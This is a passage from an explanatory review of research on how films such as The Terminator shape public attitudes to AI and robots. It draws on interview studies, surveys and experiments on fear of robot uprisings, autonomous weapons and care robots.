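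Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference in Green and Brock's experiments. Knowing that *The Terminator* is fiction should therefore do little to protect viewers who were gripped by it from its influence. Finding it far-fetched might help more, since *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story thought it more realistic. People who have never seen the film can't have been absorbed in it.

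### Years of viewing

Cultivation theory, developed by the American communication researcher George Gerbner, holds that heavy television viewers gradually come to see the world as television shows it. Patterns that many programmes share influence viewers much more than any single programme does. If the theory applies to AI, people who have seen many films about hostile machines should be more worried about AI than people who have seen few, even if they can't remember any particular film well.

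A survey that Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe in Good Authority fits this prediction. It found greater opposition to autonomous weapons only among heavy viewers of science fiction. But the shared pattern doesn't have to be frightening. SciComm Bites' *The Power of Once Upon A Time* describes research in which people who paid more attention to science fiction saw more benefit and less risk in gene editing.

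### Synthetic experience

Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, argue that people use fiction much as they use memories or facts from a textbook. They call the result a synthetic experience, and think it can even displace accurate information. Their main example is Tom Clancy, the American military thriller writer. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes their account of how President Reagan prepared for the Reykjavik summit with the Soviet leader by reading *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel about a war in Europe. Reagan also recommended the novel to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions, and Senator Dan Quayle cited it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful.

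These politicians may have liked Clancy because they already agreed with him. David Sylvan makes this objection in *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a debate about the theory. The objection applies equally to AI, because people who distrust machines may choose to watch films about evil ones.

Valerie Hudson, another contributor, points out that a story helps persuade others only if they know it too. She thinks such shared stories have become rarer now that audiences have so much to choose from. When the Pentagon wanted its officers to discuss *The Battle of Algiers* in 2003, it had to arrange a screening because so few of them knew the film. *The Terminator* may be one of the shared stories that remain.

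If synthetic experience is an important way that films shape beliefs about AI, people are likely to treat events from films as evidence about AI, and they may sometimes forget that the events came from a film.

### Something to talk with

In the routes described so far, a story changes what someone believes. The sociologist William Gamson, in *Talking Politics* (1992), instead treated media content as material that people select and use in conversation, along with their own experience and what they hear from others. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study of how students in Budapest imagine AI, starts from this approach. Gamson's approach predicts that people will use a film when it helps them make a point, whether or not they believe it, and that they will rely on films less when they have other material to draw on.

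An older British study shows how people use fiction to think about other technologies. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology, and together named more than 40 books and films. "Frankenstein" came up unprompted in about half the groups. Some people used it as shorthand for scientists who go too far, but one participant found the phrase "Franken foods" ridiculous because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

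Participants worried least about nanotechnology, the technology they associated most with science fiction, which suggests that science fiction doesn't simply frighten people. Many knew of nanotechnology mainly from *Star Trek* and similar fiction, and they were fairly relaxed about it. GM crops worried participants most, although they could hardly think of any fiction about these crops. A few people suggested *The Day of the Triffids*, and some eventually offered "Jack and the Beanstalk". Participants' objections to GM crops had more to do with powerful companies, junk food and not having been given a choice.

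The result shows that people can talk about a technology in terms of science fiction without being afraid of it. But it can't rule out harm from frightening stories, because much of the fiction people remembered about nanotechnology was hopeful, with tiny robots healing patients. Three technologies are also too few to prove a general rule.

Participants who took a frightening story seriously usually supported it with real events, such as the thalidomide disaster or mad cow disease. Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and had little information except what they had seen in films. They thought a clone would think the same thoughts as the original and blink at the same time.

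A film can also give people a narrative template, which is a familiar plot, with set roles and turning points, that they use to imagine a new situation. Someone who says "like *Terminator*" may be using the title as shorthand for danger in general, but if they go on to describe a machine waking up, turning on its makers and fighting the survivors, they are using the plot as a template. If people have templates for disaster but none for success, they should find disaster easier to describe, whichever outcome they expect.

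### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter's study separated what people can imagine from what they expect. A person can imagine a robot uprising and still be sure it won't happen. Surveys that measure only whether people worry about AI can miss this difference.

The researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two periods. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

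Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and began with what AI and robots brought to mind for the student. The interviewer asked the student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen. Vicsek and Pinter could then compare the imagined futures with the expected one, and what students claimed about themselves with what they did in the interview.

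Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Seven of the eight students who said it hadn't influenced them had brought it up, as had 43 of the other 52. The two groups were therefore about equally likely to mention it, although eight people are too few for a precise comparison. Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind, so the seven may have been right that science fiction hadn't influenced their beliefs, even though they used films to think about AI.

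### Easier to imagine, harder to believe

When Vicsek and Pinter asked students to describe a very bad future, many thought first of *The Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another described everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and then a robot dictatorship with the surviving humans living in smaller groups. He added that this probably came from a film, but he didn't know which.

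The good futures were much vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare, education and security, but many had little to say about how people would live. The most common theme was ease, with robots washing the dishes and cleaning the house. Some students described a good future in detail, drawing on their own imagination, news about AI or the peaceful opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. But they mentioned very few hopeful films. The examples were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, which is mostly about a future in which the rich have left everyone else on a ruined Earth.

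More than half the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some who chose the good future were being hopeful, because their descriptions didn't always match their answer. They call this difference in ease an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of detailed stories about good futures. As a remedy, they suggest exercises in which people agree on a future they want and then work out the steps to reach it.

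Their explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't rule out a simpler one. Even without films, disasters may be easier to describe than a comfortable life because more happens in them. One student made a similar point about stories, saying that a bad future has more potential for drama than one where everyone is happy. An experiment could help decide between the two explanations by giving some people a detailed story about a good future with AI and then asking them to invent another.

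The students expected quite different futures from the ones they could most easily imagine. They generally thought the worst futures were unlikely and the modest, convenient ones achievable. The interviews covered the next 50 to 100 years, but students typically put film-like disasters 100 to 200 years away. This allowed them to accept that a film's warning might be valid without worrying about it now.

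Most students thought films exaggerated real problems. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. One said all the films contain a little truth but are "terribly amplified". *The Terminator* may therefore leave a student worried about losing control of AI even if the student finds its killer robots unrealistic. A survey question about robot uprisings would not measure this kind of influence.

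A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers add that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots.

Hughes and Kitzinger had found a similar difference between hopes and fears. Their participants often laughed at the frightening parts of science fiction but took the hopeful parts seriously, pointing out that *Star Trek* had flip phones long before they were sold. The British groups had plenty of hopeful fiction to draw on, but the Budapest students had very little about AI. This may be because films about AI are darker than films about medicine and space travel, or because the students were younger and had grown up with different films.

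### People who haven't seen the films

"I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student told Vicsek and Pinter. Another said science fiction had never interested her and that she knew about machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes. Students like these know the basic plot, much as people who have never read *Frankenstein* know that the monster turns on its maker.

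Some research compares people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, but both groups may know the story of *The Terminator*. If the films affect everyone through jokes and conversation, this comparison will underestimate their influence.

### After ChatGPT

In 2021–22, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future, as it had been for the British focus group that knew nothing about stem cells.

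By 2024–25, many students had used ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney or similar tools. They based their expectations more on that experience and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI systems. Students in the earlier interviews often assumed that AI wouldn't be truly creative for a very long time, if ever, while some in the later ones worried that it was already taking over creative work.

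The films still mattered to students who had used AI. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the old fears more believable, while others thought it showed how exaggerated the films were. Using AI also gave students more ideas for a good future, but the future they imagined often just resembled the present with better gadgets.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people in the two periods, so they can't show that any individual changed. They also don't report how many students mentioned science fiction in each period, which would be the clearest evidence that films had become less important. News coverage of AI also grew enormously between the periods and could have prompted some of the new concerns. But Gamson's approach predicts this change, because the students now had personal experience to draw on.

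### Which routes fit the interviews

The interviews fit Gamson's approach best. Students used films they didn't believe, hadn't seen or disliked. However, the method favours this conclusion, because an interviewer can hear someone use *The Terminator* as shorthand but can't observe a belief changing slowly over ten years. Students can't reliably report such a change in themselves either.

Availability explains why the films came to mind first, but not why students thought their scenarios unlikely. One student said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* when the conversation started, but that on reflection she didn't expect anything like them. She seems to have corrected her first impression, which she might not have done in a quick survey, or when tired or frightened. The students might also have thought a disaster even less likely if they had never heard of these films.

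There is little support for absorption as an explanation. Green and Brock's most absorbed readers noticed few faults in the story, whereas most of the students criticised the films as exaggerated, and some had never watched them. But Green and Brock asked about a story people had just read, and the students may have seen *The Terminator* years earlier. Vicsek and Pinter also didn't measure how absorbed the students had been.

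The evidence on cultivation is mixed. Most students remembered a general pattern better than particular films, and could name only one or two titles that had influenced them. One student said that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. Stat Significant's estimate is lower, with AI as a villain in about half the films that feature it, though the student was surely speaking loosely. Vicsek and Pinter did not compare heavy viewers with light ones, which a proper test of Gerbner's theory would require.

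The clearest sign of synthetic experience is one student's description of a war with robots, which he couldn't trace to a particular film. But he still knew the scenes were probably fiction and offered them as something he could imagine, whereas Reagan recommended a novel as a guide to Soviet intentions.

These findings come from 60 students in one city, and Vicsek and Pinter don't claim that they represent anyone else. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than older people and quicker to tell an interviewer that films exaggerate. The interviews ended in February 2025, so they can't show how people think about the much more capable AI systems released since.

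Vicsek and Pinter asked about AI and robots together, so their results don't show whether villains with bodies affect people differently from villains without them. The two films that came up most readily, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, both have hybrid villains. But the student who imagined a civil war described people fighting robots and never mentioned a system like Skynet directing them. The robots may be easier to remember than the computer that sent them, although the interviewer had mentioned robots first.

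## Whether watching these films changes attitudes

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has wondered how people would argue about autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes him asking whether we would fear these weapons at all without science fiction. Researchers can't observe a world without the films, so they rely on two substitutes. Surveys compare people who have seen many such films with people who have seen few. Experiments show a film to randomly chosen participants, or remind them of one, and compare them with the rest.

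### Why comparing viewers isn't enough

Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are worried about robots, and that no film ever changes anyone's mind. Suppose also that worried people find robot films more interesting, so 60 per cent of them have seen *The Terminator*, compared with 30 per cent of the others. In a survey, 46 per cent of the film's viewers would be worried about robots, compared with only 20 per cent of the people who haven't seen it. The film would seem to have made people worry, even though it had no effect.

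Researchers call it self-selection when people choose their own films, and it can hide a film's real effect on attitudes. People who love gadgets, for example, may watch the most science fiction and already worry least about robots. A film could make many of them more worried and still leave them less worried, on average, than people who never watch science fiction.

Survey researchers can adjust for age, education and other differences between viewers and non-viewers, but only if they have measured them. Random assignment avoids this problem because participants don't choose whether to see the film. But an experiment usually lasts an hour or two, while a survey can pick up the effects of twenty years of viewing. If films change attitudes slowly, as cultivation theorists argue, a short experiment could miss most of their influence.

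### Surveys of viewers

In a nationally representative survey of 1,541 Americans, about 26 per cent reported heightened fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence, and exposure to science fiction predicted that fear. Sex, age, education and income were also linked to it, though only weakly.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, also used a nationally representative sample of Americans, but found that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI. The two results can be reconciled, since someone can be afraid of robots that act on their own and still want a program that helps doctors.

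People who watch frightening stories about a technology don't always oppose it. In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support research on mind uploading, copying a person's mind into a computer. Yet in one episode of *Black Mirror* a man imprisons uploaded minds as his servants, and in another an uploaded mind is repeatedly electrocuted.

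Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. About 46 per cent said they got information about AI from entertainment, and they were no more likely than the others to believe that AI could take over the world. In the whole sample, 19 per cent believed this, and 51 per cent thought AI could replace human jobs.

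People's answers varied more with whether they thought entertainment shows AI realistically. The percentages in the table come from counts that Nader and colleagues published. The first and last rows leave out people who gave neutral answers about relationships or the future.

| Belief | Among people who think entertainment shows AI realistically | Among people who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
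| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The link with a machine takeover is weak. A standard chi-square test on these counts gives about a 19% chance of a gap this large if the two groups don't differ. Nader and colleagues report a much smaller probability, 0.5%, perhaps because their test also included people with no opinion about realism.

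Even a strong link wouldn't show which belief came first. Someone who already expects machines to take over has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. People who thought entertainment was realistic were more optimistic about AI, so they can't simply have been people frightened by killer robots. They may have had other films in mind, since only 35 per cent of respondents called the *Terminator* films realistic, compared with 54 per cent for the love story *Her*.

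### Remembering hostile robots

Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, asked about particular villains, which is a more precise measure than how often someone watches science fiction. They first interviewed 13 students, nine of whom mentioned robot films. They then surveyed 433 people online, who were mostly young, well-educated Europeans, and 71 per cent of whom were women. Participants saw a list of 16 films and series and reported which of 25 robot characters they remembered and whether each seemed good or bad. They remembered nine characters on average.

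Horstmann and Krämer sorted the characters using factor analysis, a method for finding answers that go together. Nine characters formed a hostile group, including the T-800, the T-1000, Ultron and HAL, and eight formed a friendly group, including R2-D2 and WALL·E. They dropped Ava from the analysis because she didn't fit either group well enough, which is understandable given how much critics disagree about her.

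People who remembered more of the hostile robots were more likely to expect robots to become a threat, for example by trying to free themselves from humans. Each extra hostile robot remembered went with a score 0.08 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone who remembered all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person who remembered none. But films, news reports and contact with real robots together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

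The analysis controlled for how many friendly robots each person remembered, so the result isn't just a difference between science-fiction fans and everyone else. It could still reflect self-selection or memory, since a person who worries about robots may remember Ultron better than a less worried person who saw the same film. The questionnaire also asked about the films first, so people had just been thinking about the T-800 when they were asked whether robots would rebel.

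Remembering hostile robots was not clearly linked to general anxiety about humanoid robots, which the survey measured with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." The best predictor of this anxiety was technical affinity, or how much someone enjoys new devices. People with more technical affinity were less anxious, with a standardised coefficient of −0.32 (0 would mean no link and −1 usually a perfect one), and had more experience of both real and fictional robots. This pattern could hide a film's effect on anxiety in a survey.

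Horstmann and Krämer tested a more detailed model of where fears of robots come from, but rejected it because it fit the data poorly. They conclude that such fears may have many sources, and they don't claim that the films caused them.

### Do the words "killer robots" frighten people?

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have accused it of using its name to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. In one question, half the respondents read about robotic "weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In another, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about a campaign to stop "killer robots".

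A majority opposed the weapons whatever Carpenter called them, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. The small differences between wordings were within the survey's margin of error. She concluded that people fear killer robots because of what they are, not because of the label.

The result is strong evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one, because with 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance. The name could also have alarmed some people and amused others, which would leave the average almost unchanged. A reader of Carpenter's post objected that the name sounds like something from a comic book and might make people take the weapons less seriously.

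Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young describe a later test in Good Authority, run on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied the label again and added a prime, a reminder just before a question that may influence the answer. Everyone said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several about killer robots. Half did this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards.

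Neither the label nor the prime had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But heavy viewers of science fiction were already more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and they were even more opposed when the film questions came first.

In their experiment, Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, so the general difference between heavy viewers and other people is a correlation. Heavy viewers may have had other reasons to dislike these weapons.

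The effect of the prime on heavy viewers is better evidence, because those who answered the film questions first were picked at random. Fans may know stories about killer robots well enough that a list of titles brings them to mind. But Young and Carpenter found this effect only among the most devoted fans, a small part of the sample, and results from small groups are more likely to be flukes.

The lack of an effect on everyone else doesn't prove that the films have no influence on them. A list of titles takes a minute to read and includes no scenes from the films. It may also add little if people think of *The Terminator* anyway, as many of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest did. Both halves of the sample would then have had the film in mind, and the comparison would show no difference.

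*Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Carpenter, 2013) suggests that the fear may come before the films. Carpenter argues that American films and television show armed robots in many ways, so it is odd that the robot uprising has become the image people use in politics. She suspects people choose it because they are already uneasy about machines that kill on their own, which would be self-selection by a whole society. This is plausible, but a survey taken decades after *The Terminator* can't easily test it, because hardly anyone grew up without the story.

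### Other reasons to oppose armed robots

When Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or practical reasons and only a few mentioned science fiction. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, who presumably have sources of information other than films. However, someone who got an idea from a film could easily give it as a moral reason years later.

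The political scientist Michael Horowitz instead gave Americans reasons to approve of autonomous weapons, such as better protection for US troops, and found that support rose. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only favourable scenarios. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had described weapons that "turned on their masters".

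Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable scenarios because most people were already opposed, and that he strongly suspected unfavourable ones would increase opposition. The two seem to agree on this point. *The Terminator* is in effect a long unfavourable scenario, so their exchange gives some reason to expect a film to have more effect than a label, although neither of them tested a film.

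Rosendorf and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, investigated which features of the weapons people object to. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone with a human pilot or one that picks its own targets. Participants read one of five versions:

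- The control version gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.
- One version gave both drones the same risk.
- Another gave them the same risk and added that officers would answer for unlawful deaths.
- In the remaining two versions, the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians, either by a modest margin or by a large one.

In the control group, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't). When it was modestly safer, the odds were about ten times higher than when the risks were equal. This means that support rose from 7 per cent to roughly 13 per cent and then to roughly 60 per cent. Making the autonomous drone much safer had no clear further effect, and neither did promising that officers would be accountable.

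A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain the low starting figure. Without being told the risks, respondents guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a piloted one. People in the main experiment who preferred the piloted drone often wrote that a computer couldn't tell civilians from fighters.

These answers describe an unreliable machine rather than a rebellious one like Skynet, which kills people deliberately. If films were the main source of opposition, telling people that a drone makes fewer mistakes shouldn't reassure them so much, because a more capable machine would be more dangerous if it rebelled.

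Films could still contribute to the distrust. Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that stories about robots running out of control may make people expect accidents, but they didn't measure what anyone had watched. Many people still wanted a human pilot when told the risks were equal, and a follow-up survey found limited evidence that concern for human dignity was part of the reason.

### Showing people a whole film

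In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a film with or without a robot, which the surveys can't do. Their 56 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, saw one of two American films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanoid robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who investigate a man claiming to have built a time machine, and has no robot.

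The two films were about the same length, had the same IMDb rating and were little known, and the study excluded the few people who had already heard of either one. Participants also found the films equally absorbing. Any difference in their views of robots was therefore unlikely to come from one film being better.

People who saw *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanoid care robot could do. They scored a point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. This isn't very surprising, since one of the questions was whether they could name chores such a robot could do for elderly people, and they had just watched a film in which a robot does them.

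The effect of *Robot & Frank* on whether people would use a care robot was much less certain. Viewers scored 0.16 points higher, but the margin of error was about half a point either way, so the film could have slightly raised their willingness, slightly lowered it or had no effect. The difference after two weeks was just as uncertain.

Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect of watching *Robot & Frank*. People who saw the film had a clearer idea of care robots, people with a clearer idea felt more comfortable with them, and people who felt more comfortable were more willing to use them. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives a statistically significant indirect rise of 0.30 points in willingness.

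Random assignment supports only the first link in this chain. The researchers didn't decide who felt comfortable with robots, so the later links could have other causes. Someone who already liked the idea of a care robot might have paid closer attention to what it did. The researchers also point out that a clearer idea of the robots could have put some viewers off. That would help explain why the indirect effect didn't produce a clear overall effect.

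Appel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) in which some people read a short story about a robot and others read an information leaflet about it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human to them. This fits Mori's uncanny valley if the story moved the robot up the far side of the valley, where seeming more human makes a robot less eerie. But seeming more human could just as easily have made the robot eerier by moving it down the near side.

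In both experiments, the story introduced people to an unfamiliar machine without making them more hostile to it. However, *Robot & Frank* is a friendly film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have produced more negative attitudes. The experiments show that fiction can give people a more definite idea of a robot, but not whether watching a film about the T-800 would make the same students refuse a care robot, or whether they would see the two as different kinds of machine.

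Some evidence suggests that people keep fiction separate from their factual beliefs. Appel and colleagues report that David Rapp and others put information into stories and later quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from fantastic stories in their answers, but less often than information from ordinary ones. A film set in the present with one robot in it, such as *M3GAN*, might therefore influence people more than a film about a war in 2029.

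### Villains with and without bodies

None of the experiments described here compares an embodied villain with a disembodied one. Appel and colleagues compared a friendly robot with no robot at all, and Young and Carpenter asked about a mixed list of films. Horstmann and Krämer counted HAL and the T-800 in the same group of hostile robots, so their result can't show whether remembering HAL has a different effect from remembering the T-800. HAL is also the only clearly disembodied villain among their nine villains.

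Nader and colleagues came closest to testing whether embodiment matters, in focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas. They showed clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Portal* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and asked participants whether a machine's lack of a body affected how they saw it. But everyone saw the same clips, so the sessions weren't an experiment, and the published results don't include participants' answers to that question.

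Only one participant thought a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, but expected it to happen by accident, with an AI that is brilliant in one way and stupid in another destroying the world while trying to improve some product. The clips may have prompted this idea, but it is closer to the philosophers' arguments about badly chosen goals than to anything Skynet does.

Nader and colleagues also asked people whether they thought of AI as having a body. About half said it depended on the context, 19 per cent thought of it as disembodied and 16 per cent as embodied. Yet when they had to describe AI in one word, 37 per cent named a robot or an android. When choosing images they associated with AI in entertainment, 43 per cent picked killer robots and 31 per cent a disembodied voice. Robots seem to come to mind more easily, even for people who know that AI doesn't need a body,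 but the survey can't show whether films are the reason.

A proper test would need two versions of the same story, each shown to a different group. For example, a machine that looks after a family could decide the outside world is too dangerous and lock them in, and someone would die trying to leave. In one version a robot would block the door, and in the other the house's computer would keep it locked. The dialogue, motive and death would stay the same. A third group would watch a film with no machine in it, to show whether either villain had changed viewers' attitudes.

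Afterwards, researchers would have to ask about particular dangers as well as general fear. The robot might make people more nervous about having a machine in their kitchen, while the computer might make them more reluctant to let software control their locks. A single question about whether AI is dangerous could miss both changes. The groups would also have to be much larger than those in the *Robot & Frank* experiment. If people's answers varied as much as they did there, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would take about 340 people in each group.

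Showing one group *The Terminator* and another *2001* would be cheaper, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of giving the AI villain a body. The films also differ in pace, violence and much else, and many participants would already know both stories.

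## Which dangers people expect from robots and from software

The Royal Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to bring members of the British public together in 2016 to discuss machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in data instead of following fixed instructions. Participants met at weekend events in Birmingham and London and in evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. They discussed uses including driverless cars, robots that help care for older people at home, cancer screening, crime prediction and a program that writes poetry.

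For Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), participants placed each use of machine learning on a chart by its risk and its value to society. According to the report, they worried most about mistakes that could physically hurt someone, so they tended to see machines with a body as riskier than "virtual" uses such as tailored adverts and online lessons. They rated driverless cars the riskiest use, and poetry the safest and least useful. The World Economic Forum (2017) summed up the chart by saying that robots at home were scarier than AI in policing and healthcare.

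Participants in Ipsos MORI's research thought that using software for diagnosis was valuable and fairly safe, even though a program that misses a cancer can kill someone. They had heard that it already worked, and they expected an experienced doctor to check the results. Ipsos MORI described crime prediction to them as a way to help the police decide where to send their resources, so a human officer still has to act on it.

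A driverless car has a body, but it also acts without anyone checking each decision, so participants may have been reacting to the lack of supervision as much as to the body. Ipsos MORI mentions embodiment and automation together when explaining why some uses seemed riskier. The finding comes from the discussions, not from the company's separate survey of 978 people, so it can't show how common this view was in Britain.

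The machine that participants feared was the driverless car. Unlike the T-800, it kills by accident, perhaps on an icy road or when something suddenly appears in front of it. One participant in London asked how such a car could learn to deal with an accident without having one. Participants mostly saw the technology as neutral and worried about the motives of the people using it. Another Londoner feared that robots would be too obedient, and that machines would soon be taking away anyone who spoke out against the system.

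### Giving one robot more freedom

In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) varied a robot's freedom to act while keeping its body the same, so that the effects of the two could be separated. They showed 163 German university students a picture of VIVA, a home robot about as tall as a primary-school child, which was still only a design at the time.

Half the students read about VIVA, a robot that moves on command. Its owner comes home, says its name and asks for music, and the robot plays some. The other half read about a robot that moves around by itself. It notices its owner nod, offers to help and suggests the music. Both stories had the same setting and length, and both ended with the owner listening to music on the sofa.

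Stapels and Eyssel expected the more autonomous robot to leave people more torn between liking and disliking it. They first measured this ambivalence by asking students to list good and bad thoughts about having VIVA at home. A student's score was the average of the two counts minus the difference between them. Four good thoughts and four bad ones would give 4, while seven good and one bad would give −2. The average score was almost the same for both robots.

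The researchers also asked students directly how conflicted they felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.27 for the more autonomous robot and 3.96 for the less autonomous one. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how readily each student used new technology. Students trusted the two robots about equally but liked the more autonomous one better, possibly because it was better company. They also rated its behaviour as more socially acceptable.

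This is a weak test of whether autonomy makes a robot threatening. A robot that suggests a playlist is still largely under human control, and students rated it only slightly more autonomous than the other one (4.55 against 4.18 out of 7). The questions were also about mixed feelings, not danger. Stapels and Eyssel cite earlier research in which people saw autonomous robots as a threat to their physical safety, but that research described robots in general, which could include robot soldiers and driverless lorries, rather than a music-playing robot such as VIVA.

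When describing their bad thoughts in their own words, the students mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, becoming dependent on the robot or otherwise losing their own autonomy 81 times, and technical trouble 77 times. They mentioned abuse such as hacking 31 times and threats from the robot itself, such as its becoming autonomous, only 22 times. Even with a picture of a robot in front of them, students worried most often about what might happen to their information. The description had mentioned VIVA's cameras and microphones, which probably encouraged this.

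British participants associated bodies with physical harm, but they were discussing cars and machines that might lift an elderly person out of bed, whereas VIVA rolls around and talks. A body may suggest physical danger mainly when the machine is heavy or fast, or has to handle people.

Every student saw the same robot, VIVA, so the experiment can't show what difference the body made. Replacing VIVA with a smart speaker would be an easy way to find out. It would change very little else in the story, because Stapels and Eyssel based the less autonomous scene on how people use voice assistants.

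### Eight hopes and fears

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They first asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who gave a description, 42 per cent mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

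Nader and colleagues found that a higher share of Americans, 37 per cent, thought of robots, but the researchers had asked respondents for only one word. People seem to mention robots less when they can answer in a full sentence.

The survey then defined AI for everyone as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Respondents then rated eight statements about what AI might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. The table shortens the statements. "Concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means 8 to 10 on a similar scale.

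| What AI might do | Researchers' name | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make us rely too much on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Meet our desires so well that we prefer it to human company | Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
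| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | Dominance | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | Gratification | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Improve medicine so much that we live forever | Immortality | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | Ease | 53% | 13% | 48% |

Two of the supposed hopes, the perfect friend and smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited. Nearly half of respondents were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, but slightly more were concerned about being replaced or about people coming to prefer machines to each other. These slower dangers are closer to Forster's "The Machine Stops" than to *The Terminator*. The statement about being replaced covers relationships as well as jobs, which the researchers admit was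 an oversight, so it's hard to know which respondents had in mind.

None of the statements mentions a robot. The one about powerful computers doesn't mention violence either, although the researchers call it "uprising". Some people may have imagined a war with Skynet, and others a world in which computers make the important decisions. Between 20 and 23 per cent of each age group expected this scenario to affect them in their lifetime. The Budapest students thought film-like disasters were a century or more away, but they were describing something much worse than the scenario in the statement.

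Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as robots will think about armed machines when they should be thinking about biased algorithms. This is plausible. Their results show that many people associate AI with robots and that many are worried about AI, but they don't report whether the people who mentioned robots were more concerned about any of the eight statements than the people who mentioned computers.

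### Jobs, privacy and national differences

For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. Most of the researchers worked at Google. They left "AI" undefined so that people would answer based on their existing idea of it.

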